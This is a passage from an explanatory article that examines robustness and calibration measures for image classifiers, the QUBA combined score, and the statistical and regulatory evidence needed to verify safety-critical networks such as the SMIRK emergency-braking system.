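The A1 result looks even worse. Judging by the averages, accuracy on corrupted images fell from about 40% to 5%, while accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed. Hesse and colleagues believe that the recipe moves the boundaries between classes further from the training images, which helps against attacks but also encourages overfitting to the training distribution. Long training can't be the main cause, though, because A3, a related recipe that trains for only 100 epochs, had a corruption robustness of 0.04.

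A problem with the testing seems more likely. Gavrikov and Keuper also tested a ResNet-50 trained with A3. It classified 77.55% of ordinary images and 41.03% of corrupted ones correctly, a ratio of 0.53. Hesse and colleagues report a ratio of only 0.05 for the same design and recipe, but the two studies nearly agree on the original ResNet-50, with ratios of 0.54 and 0.51.

Some ordinarily trained networks in the larger study also have suspiciously low scores. One RegNet network has a corruption robustness of 0.02, while the next smaller and next larger networks in the family have 0.55 and 0.57. Gavrikov and Keuper warn that researchers sometimes prepare test images inconsistently, for example by resizing corrupted images that are already the right size. That might have happened here, but neither paper establishes the cause.

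The gain in attack robustness is doubtful too. Under AutoAttack, the A1 networks scored 0.05 instead of 0.47, while the adversarially trained networks scored 0.68.

Any such error would affect more than one comparison. A1, A3 and a third version, A2, account for at least 57 of the 326 networks. All 57 are convolutional networks with very low reported corruption robustness, and most have above-average reported attack robustness, so they may have produced much of the negative correlation between the two measures.

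### One score for all nine qualities

Hesse and colleagues combine the nine qualities into a QUBA score (Quality Understanding Beyond Accuracy):

QUBA = Σ_i w_i z_i / Σ_i w_i, where z_i = (s_i − μ_i) / σ_i

Here s_i is the network's result for quality i, and μ_i and σ_i are the average and standard deviation across the 326 networks, leaving out the top and bottom 10%. The sign of z_i is reversed for calibration error and network size, where lower is better. A network with a QUBA score of 1 is, on weighted average, one standard deviation better than the average network.

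The factor w_i sets how much each quality counts. By default it is 1 for accuracy, calibration error, class balance and size, 1/2 for object focus and shape bias, and 1/3 for each kind of robustness. The weights add up to 6, so corruption robustness gets 1/18 of the total weight and size gets 1/6.

Average corruption robustness is 0.53, with a standard deviation of 0.23. A network that got every corrupted image wrong would be 2.3 standard deviations below average, which would lower its QUBA score by 2.3/18, or 0.13. Having 33 million fewer weights than the average of 55 million would raise the score by the same amount.

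Users can change the weighting factors, but in any weighted average a large enough strength can offset any weakness. Hiera-B-Plus came second of the 326 networks, with a QUBA score of 1.03, although its calibration error was about three standard deviations worse than average. Its class balance was 0.93, so far above the average of 0.78 that it alone accounted for about the whole score.

The ranking also depends on how testers measure each quality. When Hesse and colleagues measured attack robustness with AutoAttack, adversarially trained networks took all five top places. The score of one, a ConvNeXt-B, rose from 0.36 to 1.45 despite its below-average accuracy of 0.76. Because most networks scored close to 0 under AutoAttack, this one was about 23 standard deviations above average, which added about 1.3 to its score. The rankings hardly changed when the averages and standard deviations were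 calculated from random sets of 100 networks, with an average correlation of 0.97.

### A minimum for every measure

A safety requirement can instead set a minimum for each measure. Suppose a developer requires at least 0.80 for accuracy, 0.30 for attack robustness and 0.50 for corruption robustness. These minimums are invented, but the results are from the study.

| Network | QUBA | Accuracy | Attack robustness | Corruption robustness | Meets all three? |
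|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA02-B | 1.08 | 0.88 | **0.21** | 0.81 | No |
| MaxViT-B | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.77 | Yes |
| EfficientNet-B4, A1 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.38 | **0.09** | No |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.10 | 0.83 | **0.09** | 0.65 | No |
| ConvNeXt-T, adversarial training | 0.10 | **0.73** | 0.51 | 0.60 | No |

The three networks with a QUBA score of 0.10 each fail a different requirement. EVA02-B, the top-ranked network in the study, also fails, while MaxViT-B passes with half of EVA02-B's score. If the 0.09 for EfficientNet-B4 is a testing error, a reader would at least notice it from the minimum, but not from the combined score.

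Minimums are useful only if their tests and limits are well chosen. MaxViT-B would probably fail under AutoAttack, which reduced nearly all networks without adversarial training to an accuracy below 10%. The robustness ratios also need converting into error rates. ConvNeXt-T meets the corruption limit with a ratio of 0.65, but its accuracy on corrupted images is only 54% (0.83 × 0.65), so it still gets nearly half of them wrong. A developer could use a combined score to choose among networks that meet every minimum.

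### Individual networks and unfamiliar inputs

Even a strong correlation leaves many exceptions. Object focus had the highest correlation with accuracy, at 0.72. If both qualities followed bell curves, the more accurate of two randomly chosen networks would have the better object focus only about 76% of the time. Two versions of the transformer SwinV2-B had accuracies of 0.84 and 0.85, but their attack robustness was 0.04 and 0.29.

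A network with high average performance may still give inconsistent results when retrained. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) compared 100 random seeds for each version of a dataset. In image classification, average performance had no significant correlation with the range of results across seeds.

Hesse and colleagues left out the detection of unfamiliar inputs because the results depend on the detector as well as the network. Krumpl and colleagues' experiments support this, since the best detector varied with the training recipe. But the omission means that a high QUBA score is not evidence that a supervisor will work. Robustness to new domains doesn't fill the gap, because it measures whether a network recognises a familiar object in a sketch. A supervisor also has to reject objects that belong to none of the network's classes.

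## Which measures suffice to verify a safety-critical network?

A network can meet a minimum for every measure and still not be safe enough to use. To judge whether it is safe enough, engineers need evidence, at a stated level of confidence, that a particular failure happens no more often than a set limit under specified conditions. For example, they might want to show with 95% confidence that a car fails to brake for a pedestrian in its path no more than once in 10,000 encounters on single-lane country roads, in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h. The roads, weather and speed are part of the operational design domain.

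Engineers explain how their evidence supports a limit on harm in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Accuracy, AUROC and calibration error can be part of that evidence, but none of them is such a limit. An AUROC of 0.99 doesn't show how often a car will meet an outlier or what will happen if the supervisor misses it.

### What testing can establish

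The simplest evidence is a series of tests without a failure. If a system fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A network that makes no errors on 10,000 test images has a true error rate below about 0.03%, or one image in 3,300, and any error would raise that limit.

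| Errors on 10,000 images | Measured error rate | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.03% |
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 0.10% | 0.17% |
| 50 | 0.50% | 0.63% |

The last row matches the accuracy of the best ordinary CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's analysis. Even a perfect score on 10,000 images would be too little evidence that the failure rate is at most one in 10,000.

Deaths on the road are far rarer. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Its benchmark was the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The last column assumes 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

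| Goal | Miles | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Show that the death rate is no higher than the benchmark, if nobody dies | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Measure a death rate equal to the benchmark to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| Show that the death rate is lower, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 518 years |

The first two rows use 95% confidence. The third also requires an 80% chance that the test will detect the improvement. In the second and third rows, close to 100 people would have to die during the test before there were enough data.

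At the same speed, a fleet of 10,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in about 46 days and 11 billion in a little over five years. But the company would have to put 10,000 cars on public roads before it had the evidence. If it retrained the network during the test, the miles driven before then would be evidence about a different system.

Less severe events are easier to study because they are more common. Kalra and Paddock calculate that 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a self-driving car matches the human rate of reported injuries, and 1.6 million without a crash would be enough for reported crashes. However, the car could crash less often than people do and still kill more often if its rare failures happened at high speed.

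These limits also depend on where the cars drive. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, Thomas (2016) writes that the comparison with human drivers holds only "under the same range and frequency of conditions". For example, a million miles on sunny motorways does not support a limit for city streets in the rain.

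Kalra and Paddock's calculation leaves out everything engineers know about a car before it starts driving. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a later post on the same list, suggests asking how much the driving adds to the confidence engineers already had. Suppose a car is either good, with 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, or bad, with 5. The table shows how 50 million miles without a death would change the probability that it is good.

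| Probability before driving | Probability after driving |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90.5% |
| 90% | 98.8% |

The same miles lead to very different conclusions depending on the starting probability, so the engineers have to justify the one they choose. Measures of robustness, calibration and outlier detection could help them do that, but there is no agreed way to convert these measures into a probability. The post concludes that strong claims remain hard to prove with this method too.

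### From wrong images to accidents

At 30 frames a second, a camera produces 108,000 frames an hour, so an error rate of 0.03% per frame would mean about 32 wrong frames an hour. Most of those might have no effect on the car, so multiplying the error rate per frame by the number of frames per hour doesn't give the rate of accidents.

How much a network's errors matter depends on how they cluster. Suppose each pedestrian is in view for ten frames and the network misses pedestrians in 10% of those frames. If the misses are independent, the network will miss someone in all ten frames once in 10 billion encounters. If it always misses the same people, such as those in dark coats, it will do so once in ten encounters, even though the error rate per image is the same.

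A rate of accidents per hour needs at least three other quantities:

accidents per hour = dangerous encounters per hour × share in which the network fails for too long × share of those in which nothing else prevents the accident

If a car has one dangerous encounter every 100 hours, its network fails in one in 1,000 of these encounters, and the driver prevents nine out of ten of the resulting accidents, the car would have one accident per million hours. In a city with ten times as many dangerous encounters, the accident rate would be ten times as high, even if the network worked just as well there.

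Clustering also weakens the statistical evidence. If 10,000 test frames come from only 200 encounters, a test with no failures puts an upper bound of about 1.5% on the share of encounters that fail. If the frames were independent, the bound would be 0.03% of frames.

### Turning a measure into a requirement

Henriksson and colleagues argue that machine learning needs quantitative requirements in addition to the qualitative methods in existing car standards. In a 2023 thesis, Henriksson shows how to write these requirements for a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. The examples include an overlap (IoU) of at least 95% between predictions and correct labels for objects within 80 metres, and coverage of at least 50% in the operational design domain.

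An overlap of 95% means a risk of 0.05. Without a supervisor, the network's risk was about 0.12, which failed the first requirement. When the supervisor discarded doubtful pixels, the risk fell to 0.05 at 62% coverage, so the system met both requirements.

If the requirement were an overlap of 98%, no threshold would meet it. For that case, Henriksson gives engineers the options of revising the requirement, training the network further or narrowing the operational design domain. Revising the requirement is safe only if the engineers can show that the original was stricter than necessary.

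These figures come from the images used to train the network, so they illustrate the method but are not evidence that the network would meet the requirements in use. The example also measures overlap across the whole image, whereas the requirement is for objects within 80 metres.

Henriksson includes a third requirement, on overlap over ten consecutive frames, but could not test it because the dataset's frame rate was too low.

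### A complete safety case: SMIRK

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) went further and published a full safety case for a network in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. SMIRK is an emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. Its operational design domain is very narrow: a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with a speed limit of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who moves in a straight line or stands still.

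They followed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. Its six stages are defining the scope, setting safety requirements, managing data, training the network, verifying it, and deploying it in the full system. Together, the stages produce 34 documents and other pieces of evidence.

SMIRK decides whether to brake as follows:

1. The radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds.
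2. A network called YOLOv5 looks for a pedestrian in the camera image.
3. If it finds one, an autoencoder checks whether that part of the image is an outlier.
4. A set of rules checks whether the result is physically plausible, for example that the pedestrian is not flying.
5. If the object passes these checks, the car brakes as hard as it can.

The supervisor's main purpose is to prevent braking for something that is not a pedestrian. Borg and colleagues judged that missing a pedestrian would probably be the more severe hazard, but the driver could still brake. The driver would have no chance to intervene if the car made an unnecessary emergency stop.

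The table shows four of the requirements and the results on images that the developers had kept separate from training. Bold marks a failure.

| Requirement | Network alone | With supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m: at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m: at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m: at most 0.1% | **0.21%** | 0.015% |
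| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses within 80 m: at most 1% | 0.13% | **2.3%** |

Borg and colleagues report that the supervised system meets all four requirements. However, one requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences, while their results use a limit of 3%. Under the 1% limit, neither version of the system meets all four requirements.

The supervisor removed 307 false detections within 80 metres but added 2,762 misses. All the added misses involved pedestrians less than 50 metres away, and 2,546 involved the same simulated figure, a male road worker. His clothing may have caused these misses, because the autoencoder had trained on people in casual and business clothes.

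The test used three pedestrian figures, each appearing within 50 metres in about 29,000 images. The published counts imply that the supervised system missed one of them, the road worker, in about 9% of the images showing that figure, which is above the 7% limit. SMIRK also has a requirement to recognise pedestrians whatever their appearance, but without a number for each group, the overall miss rate of 3.2% can look like a pass.

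Some false detections were harmless because the test counts a detection as false if the predicted box overlaps too little with the correct one, even when a pedestrian is there. Most of the supervised system's false detections within 80 metres were of distant children, so braking would have been right.

Per-image figures can understate the effect of a wrong rejection, because once the supervisor rejects an object, it keeps rejecting that object in later frames. A single error can therefore cancel braking for the rest of an encounter, however well the network detects the person afterwards.

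### Testing the whole braking system

Borg and colleagues also tested the complete system in 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians. SMIRK braked as soon as the radar triggered an alert in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started 15 or 20 metres from the car. In one of these, the car slowed from 11 to 3.1 metres per second before the collision, but in the other it barely slowed from 16. SMIRK never braked in 13 encounters with objects such as cubes and cones. The system also passed when the researchers repeated the tests with slightly different speeds and distances.

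These tests covered the effects of braking distance and timing, which image tests leave out, but there were just 25 encounters. Even if these were a random sample, braking in all of them would show only that the failure rate is below about 11%. The researchers instead chose them to cover every pair of conditions, such as a child at medium distance or a fast car with a stationary pedestrian. Choosing them this way finds many kinds of fault efficiently but doesn't give a failure rate for real traffic.

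The image test is also narrow despite its 208,884 images, which show three pedestrian figures and two simple shapes in scripted scenes with little variation in the background. All the pedestrians gave the same radar signal. The requirements cover only upright people, not someone lying in the road.

Borg and colleagues warn against using SMIRK in a real vehicle. They expect the requirements to carry over to real cars, but the data and deployment work would need to change the most. The safety case is still useful because other researchers can inspect the data and thresholds and find problems, such as the failures to detect the road worker.

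### What the standards require

Most of the main standards and guidance documents describe how to develop and check a system but leave developers to set the limits on a network's errors.

| Document | Version | What developers have to provide |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262, functional safety of road vehicles | 2018 | Hazard analysis, safety requirements and evidence from prescribed development and test methods |
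| ISO 21448, safety of the intended functionality | 2022 | Analysis and tests of known and unknown hazardous scenarios, and a case that the remaining risk is acceptable |
| ISO/PAS 8800, safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles | 2024 | Safety requirements, data, tests and an assurance argument for the AI components |
| AMLAS | 2021 | Evidence and arguments for each stage of developing a network |
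| EASA concept paper on AI in aviation | Issue 02, 2024; proposed Issue 03, 2026 | Evidence on learning, explainability and ethics, in proportion to the role of the AI |

ISO 26262 rates each hazard by its severity, how often people are exposed to it and how easily they can control it. The result is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with the strictest requirements at D. Henriksson reports that the software part of the standard contains 75 techniques for reducing risk. At ASIL D, about two thirds of them either don't apply to machine learning or would need changes.

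In fault injection, engineers deliberately corrupt a value in a program to see whether the system copes. They could do the same to a network's weights, but changing one weight among millions reveals little, and there are too many combinations to test. Henriksson suggests Monte Carlo dropout as a possible replacement because it shows how the predictions vary when parts of the network are switched off.

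ISO 26262 sets numerical targets for random hardware failures. At ASIL D, the target is fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. These targets do not apply to mistakes made by a network that is working as built.

ISO 21448 does cover such mistakes. Of the 103 methods Henriksson counts in the standard, 47 are for finding weaknesses and foreseeable misuse, and 56 are for testing the system and evaluating the remaining risk. The standard describes which methods to use, but developers have to decide how to measure a supervisor and what result is good enough.

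ISO/PAS 8800 is specific to artificial intelligence. It is a Publicly Available Specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. Henriksson and colleagues explain that ISO must turn it into a standard within six years or withdraw it. While ISO/PAS 8800 was still in preparation, Henriksson observed that neither it nor ISO 21448 explained how to evaluate safety measures for deep learning.

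Under AMLAS, developers set measurable requirements for performance and robustness. Borg and colleagues took SMIRK's 93% detection requirement from an example in the AMLAS guidance, then checked in their own tests that it was workable. The example is not a general pass mark, and they did not derive the requirement from an acceptable number of injuries.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) groups AI systems by how much they do without people. EASA's Issue 02 covers Level 1, where AI assists people, and Level 2, where people and AI work together. It develops "learning assurance", or evidence that developers have controlled the data, training and testing well enough for the result to be trusted. The aviation news outlet AIN (2024) reported that the agency wants people to stay involved and oversee the technology.

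Issue 02 comes closer than the car standards to the measures researchers study. It calls for bounds on how well a network generalises, and for checks of its stability and robustness. But it sets no common value for these measures. A valid bound can also be too loose to be useful, or hold only for inputs from the same source as the training data.

EASA (2026) has since proposed Issue 03, which adds Level 3, advanced automation in which the human user may be remote or absent. The proposal also covers reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules. The agency accepted comments until 12 August 2026. The evidence matters more when no person is there to step in. SMIRK's developers, for example, relied on a driver who could brake when the system missed someone.

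None of the five documents contains a universal pass mark for AUROC, calibration error or adversarial robustness. Such a mark would make little sense, because missing 5% of outliers could be tolerable in a slow warehouse robot that can stop safely but unacceptable in a car on a motorway.

### Is a sufficient set of measures possible?

Borg and colleagues believe their evidence for SMIRK's network is sufficient. The best argument for their approach is that a narrow operational design domain makes many requirements testable. Developers can list the permitted roads, speeds and types of pedestrian, then measure the network on each. For the small collision-avoidance networks used for aircraft, developers can also prove some properties for every input in a range.

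However, meeting requirements is good evidence of safety only if there are good reasons for the limits they set. If the developers decided that the system may fail in no more than one of 10,000 encounters, they would have to show why detecting 93% of pedestrians in individual images is enough to achieve this. SMIRK's safety case doesn't include that calculation, so it can show that a network met its requirements without showing how many people the system would injure.

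Other researchers think that measures of the network alone can never be enough. Borg and colleagues cite Willers and colleagues, who argue that accuracy metrics cannot determine whether a system is safe, and Haq and colleagues, who found that many safety violations don't show up when the network is tested by itself. In SMIRK, for example, some detections counted as false would lead to correct braking, while a correct detection can come too late to avoid a collision.

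Verification can be easier when engineers consider the whole system. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and either can trigger the brakes. If their failures are independent, both miss the same person once in a million encounters. Engineers could then support that figure with about 3,000 failure-free encounters for each sensor, instead of 3 million for the pair.

The saving depends on the camera and radar failing independently. If 1% of the camera's misses happen because of something that also blinds the radar, both will fail about once in 100,000 encounters, ten times as often as expected. Engineers would need evidence about these shared causes, which may be as rare as the accidents they are trying to prevent. A second sensor helps only if the system uses it as a backup. SMIRK brakes only when both the radar and the camera network detect something, so a failure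 of either one can cause a miss.

A more sceptical view is that no current evidence is enough for the most demanding uses. *On Improving Validity of Deep Neural Networks in Safety Critical Applications* (Henriksson, 2020) found that deep learning lacked proper ways to design test cases and training datasets, or to trace an error to its cause. Henriksson's 2023 thesis concludes that developers should not use deep learning in a safety-critical system if they cannot ensure its performance. Henriksson prefers a weaker system with known limits to an excellent one that can fail unexpectedly.

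Testing alone would take about 300 million hours without a failure to show that a network causes fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. For 100 cars, that is about 340 years of continuous driving. Hardware engineers can avoid such tests by calculating a circuit's failure rate from the known failure rates of its parts, but nobody has a comparable method for a network's weights.

The case for holding networks to a higher standard than other software is that the techniques for verifying them are less proven. Developers can't test ordinary software for 300 million hours either, and ISO 26262 doesn't require them to. It relies instead on techniques that have reduced failures in the past. Many of those techniques require a specification that engineers can compare with the code, and a pedestrian detector has no complete specification. The techniques used in their place lack a similar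 record. Henriksson considers the experiments on supervisors too few for a general consensus and recommends testing supervisors on large fleets of vehicles.

Kalra and Paddock expect some uncertainty to remain even after simulations, focused tests and analysis of the software. They suggest pilot projects in which developers, insurers, governments and consumers share the liability, under rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in. The pilots would produce data from real use but also expose people to a risk that nobody had yet been able to measure. A pilot in a small area, at low speed and with a safety driver would limit that exposure, but its results would support use only in similar conditions.
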